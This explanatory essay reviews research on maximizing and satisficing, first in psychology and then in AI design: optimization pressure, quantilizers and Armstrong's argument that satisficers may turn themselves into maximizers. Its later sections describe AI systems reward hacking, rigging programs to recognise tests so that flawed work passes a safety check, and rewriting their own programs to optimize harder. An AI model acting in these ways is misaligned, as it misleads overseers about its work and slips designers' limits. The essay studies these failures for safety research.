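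The questionnaire was answered by 1,747 people, including students, health care workers, travellers at a train station and people waiting for jury service. Scores ranged from 1.15 to 6.62 and averaged 3.88. The scale has no natural cut-off between maximizers and satisficers, so researchers often split their sample at the median and compare the two halves. Scores seem fairly stable over time. When 102 students took the test four times over nine months, the correlations between their first scores and their later ones ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

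High scorers reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more symptoms of depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.25 means that about 58% of the lower-scoring half would be in the happier half of the sample, compared with 42% of the higher-scoring half. The correlation with happiness ranged from −0.10 to −0.34 across samples.

Schwartz and colleagues suspected that regret was the link between maximizing and unhappiness. When they controlled for regret, the correlation between maximizing and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. They warned against reading too much into this, because regret was closely related to several of the other measures and nobody had manipulated it. Some of the association may also come from the questions themselves. One of the 13 statements is about often fantasizing about a very different life, which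 an unhappy person has a reason to agree with however she makes her choices. That statement was about as closely tied to the regret items as to the items on searching.

An experiment with 84 students tested the role of regret more directly. Each student split a sum of $8 to $15 with a computer that imitated the responses of real players. If the computer rejected the student's offer, neither side got anything. In one version of the game, the student also learned the smallest offer the computer would have accepted, so she could regret being too generous. High scorers should have been especially dissatisfied in this version, but they weren't. In both versions, they were less satisfied than low scorers when their offer succeeded (the correlation between score and satisfaction was about −0.3), but not when it failed.

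Schwartz and colleagues suggest that high scorers avoided some regret by offering less when they knew they would see the minimum. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that high scorers give lower ratings to good outcomes of any kind.

### Better salaries, lower satisfaction

If maximizers search harder, they should get better results. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) tested this on 548 students, mostly in their final undergraduate year, at 11 colleges and universities. The students answered 11 of the scale's items in November 2001, when they were starting to look for jobs. They were surveyed again in February, during applications and interviews, and in May, when they were accepting offers. About 70% replied to the second survey and 56% to the third.

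Students in the higher-scoring half accepted jobs paying an average of $44,515 a year, 20% more than the $37,085 average in the lower-scoring half. But they rated their satisfaction with the job at 7.02 out of 9, compared with 7.58 for the lower-scoring half. They also felt more stressed, anxious and pessimistic in all three surveys.

Both groups were fairly satisfied, and the gap between them was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The salary gap was larger, a little over half a standard deviation, but some of it could reflect differences in the students' subjects and universities. After adjusting for university rank, subject, grades, age and gender, Iyengar and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the nine-point scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary. Among students with the same salary, each extra point was associated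 with 0.43 points less satisfaction. The estimates come from just over a hundred students, because they include only those who had accepted a job and reported its salary.

More searching may not explain why high scorers earned more, since they got no more interviews or offers than low scorers. They relied more on company rankings, career advisers, family and comparisons with classmates, and this statistically accounted for part of the salary gap. Such sources may have steered them towards employers that pay well, though not necessarily towards jobs they would enjoy.

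High scorers were also more likely to daydream about jobs they weren't pursuing and to wish they had pursued more options. Controlling for these two habits halved the estimated association between maximizing and low satisfaction. The study measured job quality only by salary, and the students rated their satisfaction before starting work. It therefore shows that high scorers were less pleased with the offers they had accepted, but doesn't show whether they were less happy in the jobs.

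### Three traits in one score

Adding the 13 ratings assumes that they all measure the same thing. Suppose one person gives a 7 to all four statements about finding choices hard and a 3, meaning mild disagreement, to the other nine. A second person gives a 1 to the statements about difficulty, a 6 to those about searching and a 5 to those about standards. Both average 4.2, which is above the mean, so both may count as maximizers. Yet the first is indecisive and says she neither searches much nor has high standards.

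*On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) reviews 11 scales published by then, many of them designed to fix this problem. Nenkov and colleagues (2008) analysed answers from more than 5,000 people and concluded that high standards, searching for alternatives and difficulty in deciding should be scored separately. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) published a scale about wanting the best, with statements such as "I am a maximizer," and left out difficulty. Lai (2010) also left out difficulty. Turner and colleagues (2012) kept search and difficulty but dropped high standards.

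The association with unhappiness depends heavily on which of these a scale measures:

| Scale | What it measures | Relation to wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Standards, search and difficulty combined | Less happiness, more depression |
| Nenkov and colleagues | High standards | None with happiness, life satisfaction or depression |
| Nenkov and colleagues | Search | Less life satisfaction |
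| Nenkov and colleagues | Difficulty | Less life satisfaction, more depression |
| Diab and colleagues | Wanting the best, with some search | None with life satisfaction |
| Lai | High standards and search | More optimism |
| Turner and colleagues | Search | None with happiness or optimism |
| Turner and colleagues | Difficulty | Less happiness and optimism |

Wanting the best doesn't seem to make people unhappy by itself. Difficulty in deciding is most consistently related to low wellbeing, while the results for search are mixed. People who want the best do tend to report more regret, even when they are no less satisfied with life. Regret correlated with all three of Nenkov's parts and with both Diab's and Lai's scales.

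Difficulty in deciding may not belong in the definition of maximizing. In *What does it mean to maximize?*, Cheek and Goebel (2020) ran two studies with a total of 639 people and argue that this difficulty is indecisiveness, which psychologists already studied as a separate trait. If they are right, some of the early evidence that maximizers are unhappy was evidence that indecisive people are unhappy.

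Dalal and colleagues (2015) made the opposite proposal, that maximizers differ from satisficers only in having high standards. Cheek and Schwartz object that a satisficer can also have very high standards, but differs from a maximizer because she stops searching as soon as an option meets them. This is correct on Simon's definition. In the earlier example with no upper limit on quality, a searcher who refused all but the top one in 2,500 options was still satisficing.

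Cheek and Schwartz propose that a maximizer is someone who wants to choose the best option and seeks out and compares alternatives to find it. On this definition, a shopper who buys the top-rated washing machine in a consumer magazine isn't a maximizer, even if she wants the best. She may still be optimizing if the magazine's ratings match her preferences, because she has then found the best machine with hardly any search. Being a maximizer in the psychologists' sense is therefore not necessary for optimizing. It isn't sufficient either, because a maximizer can miss the best option or search more than is worthwhile.

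Turner and colleagues also measured satisficing on its own scale instead of treating it as a low score for maximizing. People who scored high on it were happier and more optimistic. But some of its statements, such as "I accept that life often has uncertainty", have little to do with stopping at the first acceptable option, and agreeing with them may just reflect a calm temperament. Cheek and Schwartz prefer a scale by Misuraca and colleagues (2015), on which people report whether they stop at the first alternative that works for them.

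### Whether high scorers decide differently

People's answers to a questionnaire about how they choose may not match what they do. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2007) compared scores on the 2002 scale with tests of decision-making among 360 people in the Pittsburgh area. The tests checked, for instance, whether people judged beef described as "20% fat" the same as beef described as "80% lean", and whether they could ignore money they had already spent. People who scored higher on the scale did slightly worse on the tests (a correlation of −0.19).

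They also reported more bad outcomes from a list of 41, ranging from ruining clothes in the laundry to spending a night in jail. Differences in education and social background explained only part of the gap in test results. High scorers also described themselves as more spontaneous than low scorers did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they search exhaustively before choosing.

*On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (2024), a review of work on having too many options, repeats the common summary that maximizers make objectively better decisions but feel worse about them. The salary study supports the claim about better decisions, but the Pittsburgh study suggests the opposite. Both could be true if high scorers try more things. Someone who applies for more jobs, for example, can expect more offers and more rejections. Cheek and Schwartz describe work by Polman (2010)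 in which maximizers had more good outcomes and also more bad ones.

A more direct test is to watch people search. *Maximizing Scales Do Not Reliably Predict Maximizing Behavior in Decisions from Experience* (Harman, Weinhardt and Gonzalez, 2018) reports two experiments in which people chose between two options whose payoffs they could learn only by trying them. In one version, they chose repeatedly and were paid each time. In the other, they could sample both options as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. People differed in how much they maximized, but none of three leading scales predicted these differences.

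At least in these tasks, the questionnaires and the behavioural measures captured different things, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scales as evidence about stopping rules. It isn't decisive, because the scales may work better for decisions like looking for a job or a partner, which are very different from choosing between two unlabelled options.

*Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions, and Re-Maximize More* (2025) used 2022 records from Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, instead of a questionnaire to measure how far individual shoppers followed a maximizing strategy. Shoppers who maximized more gave up on more purchases before deciding and showed more regret afterwards. The association with regret therefore doesn't depend entirely on people's descriptions of themselves. But shopping records can't establish whether the extra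 comparisons caused the regret or whether shoppers compared more because they were hard to please.

### How large the association with wellbeing is

*The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of this research so far, combining 683 results from 108 papers and 47,245 people. It confirms that maximizers have lower wellbeing on average. The deficit is smaller when conditions let people focus on the process of choosing instead of the outcome. Simpler choices also reduce it, but less consistently.

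An earlier version of the analysis, with 197 results, separated positive from negative wellbeing. After a correction for the unreliability of questionnaires, maximizing had an average correlation of only −0.10 with positive measures such as happiness and life satisfaction. By the same calculation as before, about 53% of low scorers would be in the happier half, compared with 47% of high scorers. The average correlation with negative measures was much larger, at 0.48, but these included regret, which correlated more strongly with maximizing than depression and anxiety did. In studies that used Diab's scale, maximizing was associated with slightly higher positive wellbeing.

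Newer studies have focused on when maximizing might benefit people. *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making* (2024) surveyed South Koreans in their thirties and forties and found that those who maximized in love and work tended to find more meaning in their lives, which was in turn linked to greater life satisfaction. *Adaptive aspects of maximizing in times of COVID-19* (2024) similarly links maximizing to wellbeing through people's efforts to cope with the pandemic. Statistical models of this kind can show that a proposed explanation fits people's answers, but not that becoming a maximizer would make anyone more satisfied, despite the word "enhances" in the Korean study's title.

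*How decision-styles and cultural orientation influence entrepreneurial and social entrepreneurial intentions* (2023) notes that maximizers' pattern of doing better but feeling worse also appears to depend on culture. But researchers in different countries often use different scales, which makes comparisons difficult. The Korean and Spanish literatures, for example, don't share a standard questionnaire. *Validation of the Maximizing Tendency Scale in a Spanish Nursing Population* (2025) adopts Diab's definition of maximizing as a single trait, while the COVID-19 study divides it into standards, search and difficulty.

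### What the trait shows about optimization

None of these scores identifies the function a person maximizes, if there is one. Someone who agrees that she never settles for second best might compare every option or take the first one that meets a demanding standard. The scales therefore have no bearing on redescribing satisficing as optimization, which requires a record of choices rather than attitudes.

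High scorers in the job study got higher salaries, but this doesn't bear on the cost-inclusive reduction, because a higher salary doesn't show that someone stopped searching at the right point. The house seller who paid $200 for each offer got a higher price with a standard of $19,000 than with one of $16,000, but the extra search costs used up the whole difference. A researcher who recorded only sale prices would conclude that the seller did better with the higher standard. In fact, the seller stopped too early with the lower standard and too late with the higher one, and lost the same amount in both cases.

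The job study didn't measure the time and effort students put into searching. Among students outside the top 15 universities, the typical high scorer expected to make 20 applications and the typical low scorer 10. If the ten extra applications took 50 hours and produced the whole $7,430 salary gap, that work earned about $149 an hour in the first year alone. Judged on money alone, the low scorers would then have stopped too soon. But high scorers got no more interviews than low scorers, which makes it doubtful that extra applications explain the gap.

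Money may also be the wrong objective. Suppose the house seller dislikes dealing with buyers so much that each offer costs her the equivalent of $600 in annoyance, on top of the $200. Her total cost is then $800 an offer, which makes $16,000 the optimal standard. She would score low on the scale and look like someone who settles for less, while doing as well as possible given her preferences. The choosier seller's standard of $19,000 would be optimal only if each offer cost her $50. If each costs her $200, she is searching past the optimum, and regret or worry would make her even worse off.

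Even an optimal searcher can have reason for regret, so regret doesn't show that someone searched too long. If the seller uses the best standard, $18,000, and keeps watching the market after she sells, she has about a 39% chance of seeing a higher offer among the next five. She was still right to stop, because she would have had to pay for those offers without knowing what they were. The high scorers in the job study wished they had pursued more options, not fewer.

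The wellbeing findings are more relevant to the choice-of-method reduction. If satisficing makes people happier, an optimizer who wanted to be happy would choose to satisfice. This argument requires satisficing to cause the happiness, which correlations with a trait can't establish, since unhappiness may make people doubt their choices. Experiments are better evidence. Cheek and Schwartz describe studies in which Ma and Roese (2014) put people into a maximizing frame of mind and found that they became more regretful, less satisfied and more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen.

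Even so, the better method could depend on whether the decision can be reversed. Shiner (2015) found that maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after irreversible decisions but more satisfied, at least in the short term, after reversible ones. Someone who wants the best job may also reasonably accept some unhappiness to get it.

To tell contented optimizers from people who stop too soon, researchers would need to know each person's standard, how much time searching takes, how it affects the person's mood, and what else the person could have found. They could then vary when people stop, for example by randomly assigning some job seekers to take the first offer that meets a standard they have written down beforehand, and others to keep looking for another month. They would need to record pay, hours spent searching, weekly mood, and satisfaction a year into the job.

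If searching longer left low scorers worse off overall, they had probably been stopping near their best stopping point, but if it left them better off, they had been stopping too soon. If high scorers gained from stopping earlier, they would have been searching past the optimum. If they were just as regretful no matter when they stopped, their regret would have more to do with temperament than with how long they searched. Asking everyone to rate the same imaginary jobs would also show whether high scorers simply give lower ratings, as the bargaining game suggests they might.

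Another test is whether people change their method to suit the problem. Cheek and Schwartz describe a mathematical model by Álvarez, Rey and Sanchis (2014) in which a person divides limited time between choosing and other activities. Comparing every option can be best when there are few, but satisficing becomes better as the number grows. Someone who allocated her time optimally would therefore act like a maximizer with three options and like a satisficer with three hundred. Someone who used the same method in both cases would better fit the psychologists' idea of a stable trait, but would be further from the optimum.

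## How hard a satisficing machine pushes on its goal

If satisficing is really optimization, building a machine to satisfice may not make it pursue its goal any less forcefully. The argument runs as follows:

1. A satisficing machine's choices maximize some objective.
2. A machine that maximizes an objective pushes on it without limit.
3. So building a machine to satisfice doesn't limit how hard it pushes.

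The first premise is often true, but an observer may have constructed the objective to fit the machine's choices. The conclusion matters only if the machine pushes without limit on the score its designers gave it. The employer who hires the first good-enough candidate maximizes a ranking that puts Baker above Clark, but she doesn't maximize quality, since Clark is the better candidate.

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI safety, describes a case in which the worry is justified. A machine has to paint one car pink, and its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This resembles Simon's two-valued payoff, but if the machine maximizes expected utility, it will prefer a 0.9999 probability of success to 0.999. Although its target is modest, it has no point at which to stop, and it may use any amount of energy to raise the probability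 a little further.

A threshold satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a set level, such as 0.95. But Arbital objects that an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success also passes. How hard the machine pushes on its goal therefore depends on how it picks among acceptable plans and on where the plans come from.

### Why a high score can be a bad sign

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the machine a proxy objective, a measurable score that may not match their goals. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) describes a program that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling to hit the same boost again and again, without ever finishing the race.

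The problem persists in recent language models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that researchers trained by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Of 320 examples kept out of the training, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and it improved on only 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Their score on a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

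*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share the same base. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, when many options are scored imperfectly, the one with the highest score is likely to be overrated. They prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once.

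As a machine optimizes an imperfect proxy harder, true quality often rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this pattern in experiments from 2023, in which a fixed scoring model stood in for human judges. But an imperfect proxy doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option. The score still ranks the options correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one can't make the results worse.

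Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why proponents of weaker optimization favour it: they expect that a machine has to push harder to find an exploit than to find the behaviour its designers want. This does not seem to have held for the legal model. After 15, 30 and 45 of its 476 training steps, it got 50%, 44% and 33% of 84 examples right, while its proxy score rose. The sample is small, but accuracy seems to have fallen from early in training. Stopping sooner would have limited the damage but would not have made the model more accurate than it was at the start.

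### Measuring pressure in bits

To measure how hard a machine pushes on its goal, we need a baseline distribution, which is the spread of options that would be chosen if the score played no part. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several measures that start from a default distribution of this kind. The default can represent what happens if the agent takes no action.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed one such measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It depends on how rarely the baseline produces an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If the baseline does so one time in eight, the outcome counts as 3 bits of optimization, because 8 is 2³. The measure scores a single result, so it includes luck. Picking at random from a continuous range scores about 1.4 bits on average.

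To measure a method of choosing, it is better to compare all its probabilities with the baseline's. Let B(x) be the baseline probability of option x and P(x) the probability that the machine chooses it. The optimization pressure is

Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/B(x)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the machine chooses exactly as the baseline does. If the machine rules out half of the baseline and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, each remaining option becomes twice as likely, and the pressure is 1 bit. If it rules out three-quarters, the pressure is 2 bits.

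### Taking the first acceptable draw

Suppose a satisficing machine draws plans independently at random from the baseline, and a share q of the baseline meets its standard. It chooses a particular acceptable plan x on the first draw with probability B(x). It chooses x on the second draw with probability (1 − q) · B(x), because the first plan must have failed, and so on. These probabilities add up to B(x)/q.

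The machine never takes an unacceptable plan, and it takes each acceptable plan 1/q times as often as the baseline would, where q is the probability that the baseline picks an acceptable plan. The pressure is log₂(1/q) bits. One offer in five meets the house seller's standard of $18,000, so a program that uses this standard exerts 2.3 bits of pressure.

This also limits the risk. If one baseline plan in 10,000 is harmful and the machine accepts one plan in five, its chance of taking a harmful plan is at most one in 2,000. The chance is that high only if every harmful plan meets the standard. If harmful plans pass as often as other plans, the risk stays at one in 10,000.

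These limits don't depend on how many plans the machine could examine. For a machine that draws N options and takes the best, the limit rises with N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that such a machine's divergence from the baseline is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. This comes to 1.2 bits for 5 options, 5.2 for 100 and 18.5 for a million. The satisficer that accepts one plan in five stays at 2.3 bits even if it could draw a million.

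Choosing the best of five options exerts less pressure than satisficing with a standard that one option in five meets, though either method can multiply a baseline risk by up to five. So a machine can maximize without pushing hard if it has few options to compare. But unlike a satisficer, it pushes harder as it gets more options.

In this example, the satisficer also maximizes closeness to the baseline, subject to meeting its standard. Any method that always meets the standard must exert at least log₂(1/q) bits, and taking the first acceptable draw exerts exactly that. The machine can therefore correctly be described as optimizing, but optimizing for closeness to the baseline gives no reason to expect extreme plans.

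### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a machine with the same distribution of choices. It ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q. The baseline might be the actions a human would be likely to take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, describes the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing.

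*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody can be sure that any one apple is. If the heap holds 10,000 apples and the machine picks at random from the top 1% by score, its chance of taking the rotten one is at most 1%. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring apple will take the rotten one every time if that one scores highest.

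A quantilizer fixes the share q of options it accepts, so its standard depends on the options. A satisficer fixes the standard instead. The two make the same choices until the options change. If the best offers for a house fall from $20,000 to $18,100 and the lowest stay at $10,000, a satisficer with a standard of $18,000 accepts only one offer in 81, and its pressure rises from 2.3 to 6.3 bits. A quantilizer that takes the top fifth would accept offers down to about $16,500, and its pressure would stay at 2.3 bits. A satisficer's pressure is therefore limited only if its standard is reasonably easy to meet.

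Taylor also proved that if the score leaves out some harm that actions cause, a machine that picks from the top tenth causes, on average, at most ten times as much of that harm as the baseline. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

Carey shows that this guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an action. Suppose half of the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, but a machine that picks from the top half could end up with only the costly actions. No action is more than twice as likely as before, but we can no longer use the average to judge how bad the result could be.

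Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopper was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. Programs that maximized the score did badly on the true objective in all three tasks. Quantilizers, which push less hard on the score, did better, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopper task, when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

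Getting good results this way also takes a lot of computing power. The average number of draws is 1/q, so each extra bit of pressure doubles it. Ten bits take about 1,000 draws and twenty take about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that developers might do better to use the same computing power on a larger model. Google DeepMind's report likewise says that weaker optimization would probably reduce performance significantly, and that the tradeoff is probably not worthwhile.

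### Fixed standards and standards that follow the search cost

According to the cost-inclusive reduction, a satisficer's standard is the reservation value. If a designer calculates this value once and builds it into the machine, the standard stays fixed. But if the machine recalculates the value whenever it becomes able to draw options with fewer resources, its standard rises and it pushes harder on its goal.

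Suppose options' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An option's true value equals its score, except that the options with the top 5% of scores are exploits worth nothing. The machine chooses based only on scores and the effort of searching.

| Cost per draw | Optimal standard | Share accepted | Pressure in bits | Exploits among accepted options | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
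| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 0.045 | 0.7 | 30% | 1.7 | 17% | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 20% | 2.3 | 25% | 0.66 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10% | 3.3 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 2% | 5.6 | 100% | 0 |

At a cost of 0.02, a machine with a fixed standard of 0.8 and one that calculates its standard make identical choices, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. If the cost falls to 0.0002, the machine with the fixed standard stays at 2.3 bits and an average true value of 0.66, while the other rises to 5.6 bits and chooses only exploits.

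A fixed standard of about 0.69, rather than 0.8, would give the highest true value, but the designers could find it only if they knew where the exploits begin.

With the Pareto distribution, which has no highest score, the pressure grows much faster as the cost per draw falls. At a cost of 0.1, the optimal standard is 10, which one option in 100 meets, so the pressure is 6.6 bits. At a cost of 0.01, the standard is 100, which one option in 10,000 meets, so the pressure is 13.3 bits. The machine can then multiply a baseline risk by up to 10,000, rather than 100. If its standard had been fixed at 10, the pressure would have stayed at 6.6 bits and only the search cost would have fallen.

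The reduction can therefore be correct about both machines' standards when their designers switch them on, yet fail to show that the machines will push equally hard later. *Embedded Agency* argues that some proxy failures tend to appear only under stronger optimization, so tests of the second machine at 2.3 bits may reveal little about how it will behave at 5.6 bits.

### Charging for information

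Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, charge the chooser for information instead of for each draw. The further its probabilities move from the baseline, the more it pays. If U(x) is the score of option x and 1/β is the price of information, it chooses P to maximize

Σ P(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/B(x)).

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the optimization pressure, again in units of about 1.44 bits. The solution is

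P(x) = B(x) · e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is zero, information is too expensive to use and the chooser follows the baseline. As β grows, information gets cheaper and the choices concentrate on the highest scores.

Ortega and Braun say this account of satisficing avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. Their chooser searches at random until its resources run out, without reasoning about its own limits, and an observer uses the formula to describe the result. In their example, the chooser draws numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps the highest so far. If each draw costs 0.02, the best number of draws is about 35. This is closer to Stigler's fixed sample than to Simon's rule, because the chooser has no standard for "good enough" and doesn't stop when it finds a 10.

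In this model, a satisficer is a weak maximizer that gets stronger as information becomes easier to obtain, which a higher β represents. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pressure is 1.9 bits when β is 10, 5.2 when β is 100 and 8.5 when β is 1,000. It keeps rising, as it does for a machine that recalculates its standard.

The result is different with Simon's two-valued payoff, which scores acceptable options 1 and all others 0. The formula then multiplies the weight of every acceptable option by e^β and leaves the other weights unchanged. When 20% of the baseline is acceptable, the pressure is 0.7 bits at β = 2 and 2.1 bits at β = 5, and it never exceeds 2.3 bits. As the penalty on information falls to zero, the chooser's probabilities approach those of a satisficer that takes the first acceptable draw.

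This is a counterexample to the second premise, that whatever maximizes an objective pushes on it without limit. But it works only if the chooser can be certain that an option is acceptable. The machine that paints cars pink also has a two-valued payoff, but it can never be certain of success, so it always has a reason to try harder.

Developers use the same formula in practice. Khalaf and colleagues write that almost all current methods for aligning language models aim for a high score while penalizing divergence from the original model. But a large enough scoring error can outweigh the penalty. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, except that one option in a million scores 3 by mistake. With β at 10, the formula picks that option more than 99.9% of the time. A satisficer that accepts any score of at least 0.8 would pick it about five times in a million. Carey warns more generally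 that adding a reward for imitation to the score can lead to arbitrarily large losses when the score is wrong.

### When the limit fails

The limits of log₂(1/q) bits and 1/q times the baseline risk are relative to the distribution that the plans come from, so they don't cover any selection made before the satisficer receives the plans. Suppose a planning program compares 1,000 random plans and passes only the highest-scoring one to the satisficer. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the standard is 0.8, the satisficer accepts nearly every plan it sees and adds almost no pressure. But the planning program has already exerted about 8.5 bits of pressure and may have made a harmful plan 1,000 times as likely.

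The source of a machine's plans may also optimize, in ways that are harder to see. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model that imitates people as the baseline from which plans are drawn. If we ask such a model for the work of a brilliant scientist and keep only its most impressive answers, some of those answers may imitate a deceptive AI posing as a scientist.

Training a model for high scores also changes the baseline. If the exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* applied to plans, a satisficer that accepted one plan in five from DeepSeek-V3 would choose an exploit at most 3% of the time. For the same satisficer with plans from R1-Zero, the limit would be about 70%.

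A baseline can become dangerous even if the plans stay the same. Suppose engineers write plans for a test system, where deleting files is usually harmless, and one plan in 10,000 does damage. A machine that accepts one plan in 100 then has at most a 1% chance of doing damage. If they connect the machine to live records, where one in 100 of the same plans would do damage, that limit rises to 100%.

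Repeated decisions weaken the limit too, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a machine chooses ten advertisements in a row, each time from the top tenth by expected sales. Each choice adds 3.3 bits, so the total can reach 33 bits. If the most misleading tenth always sells best, all ten advertisements will come from that tenth, which would happen by chance once in ten billion series. The machine could instead choose a complete series of ten from the top tenth of all such series. The total would then be 3.3 bits, but the machine couldn't adjust later advertisements to the results of earlier ones.

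Designers may add a safety check, so that the machine accepts only plans that both meet the standard and pass the check. Suppose a machine has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. Of every 1,000 plans in the baseline, nine repair it properly and three cheat. Two of the cheating plans alter the tests, which the safety check detects. The third makes the program recognize the tests and give the expected answers, which the check misses. The machine therefore accepts ten plans in 1,000, one of which cheats. If the fault is harder to repair and only one plan in 1,000 does it properly, half of the accepted plans cheat, and if no plan repairs it properly, all of the accepted plans cheat.

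*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in small simulated worlds, without training them for the tasks. The models consistently earned high visible rewards while doing worse on safety objectives that the rewards left out. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. A satisficer that drew its plans from these models and checked only the visible reward would accept many of the same failures, and requiring a higher reward could make them more common.

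## Whether an artificial satisficer stays one

A machine that takes the first acceptable plan doesn't optimize hard for its goal in choosing it, as long as its plans come from a harmless source. But an acceptable plan may be to rewrite the machine's own program or to build another machine, and the resulting machine may optimize much harder than the original did when it chose the plan.

### Armstrong's argument

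Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of 9. This is a threshold satisficer, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that such a machine may turn itself into a maximizer:

1. A maximizer can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, because wherever the two would decide differently, the satisficer's decision has a lower expected utility.
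2. So if the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its target, it can also reach the target by becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that maximizer.
3. If the strategy is complicated and the machine can easily change its own program, becoming a maximizer is the simpler way.

Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers manage to ban every version of this plan.

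The first step has exceptions. Armstrong mentioned cases in which others penalize a machine for being a maximizer. A maximizer that compares every plan before acting may also use up the time it needed for making paperclips, so the satisficer gains only if it becomes a maximizer that limits its deliberation.

In the choice-of-method reduction, an optimizer chooses to satisfice because thinking takes effort. Armstrong argues almost the reverse, that a satisficer chooses to optimize because working out a strategy takes effort and changing its program doesn't. Which argument applies to a particular machine depends on how easily it can change its program and how hard its task is.

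### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. A contestant with a target of 9 enters a game that starts with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

She knows that if she wins as a satisficer, she will take the 9 because they meet her target. Before the toss she therefore expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

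The example works only if the losing prize is at least 8 paperclips but less than 9. If the loser got 9, the contestant would reach her target without rewriting herself, while with a losing prize of 7 even a maximizer would expect only 8.5, too few to reach it.

She also doesn't have to become a maximizer. She could decide before the toss to raise her standard to 10 if she wins, as the house seller with a deadline set a separate standard for each day. Or she could lower her standard to 8.5, as Simon's satisficers do when they can't find anything satisfactory.

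Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer would refuse the 9 without rewriting itself if it chose a strategy for the whole game and kept to it. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. It does in this game, but if several strategies reached the target, it could choose one that wasn't the best.

Becoming a maximizer has the advantage of working in games the contestant hasn't analysed. Armstrong added that a machine unable to work out all the right strategies beforehand might rewrite itself as a precaution. That is more plausible for a long, unpredictable task than for a two-step game.

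### Which satisficer, and how far from its target

The argument also depends on what kind of satisficer the machine is. A capped maximizer with a cap of 9 assigns the same utility to 9 and 10 paperclips, so its expected utility is 8.5 whether or not it rewrites itself. A probability maximizer has a 50% chance of reaching 9 either way. Neither gains anything by becoming a plain maximizer, and both could do worse, because a plain maximizer would choose a 90% chance of 100 paperclips over a certain 10.

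When a commenter raised this kind of objection, Armstrong replied that such machines are already maximizers of a bounded utility function. The two agreed that they were now arguing about words. The choice still matters to a designer, because the two kinds of machine fail in different ways.

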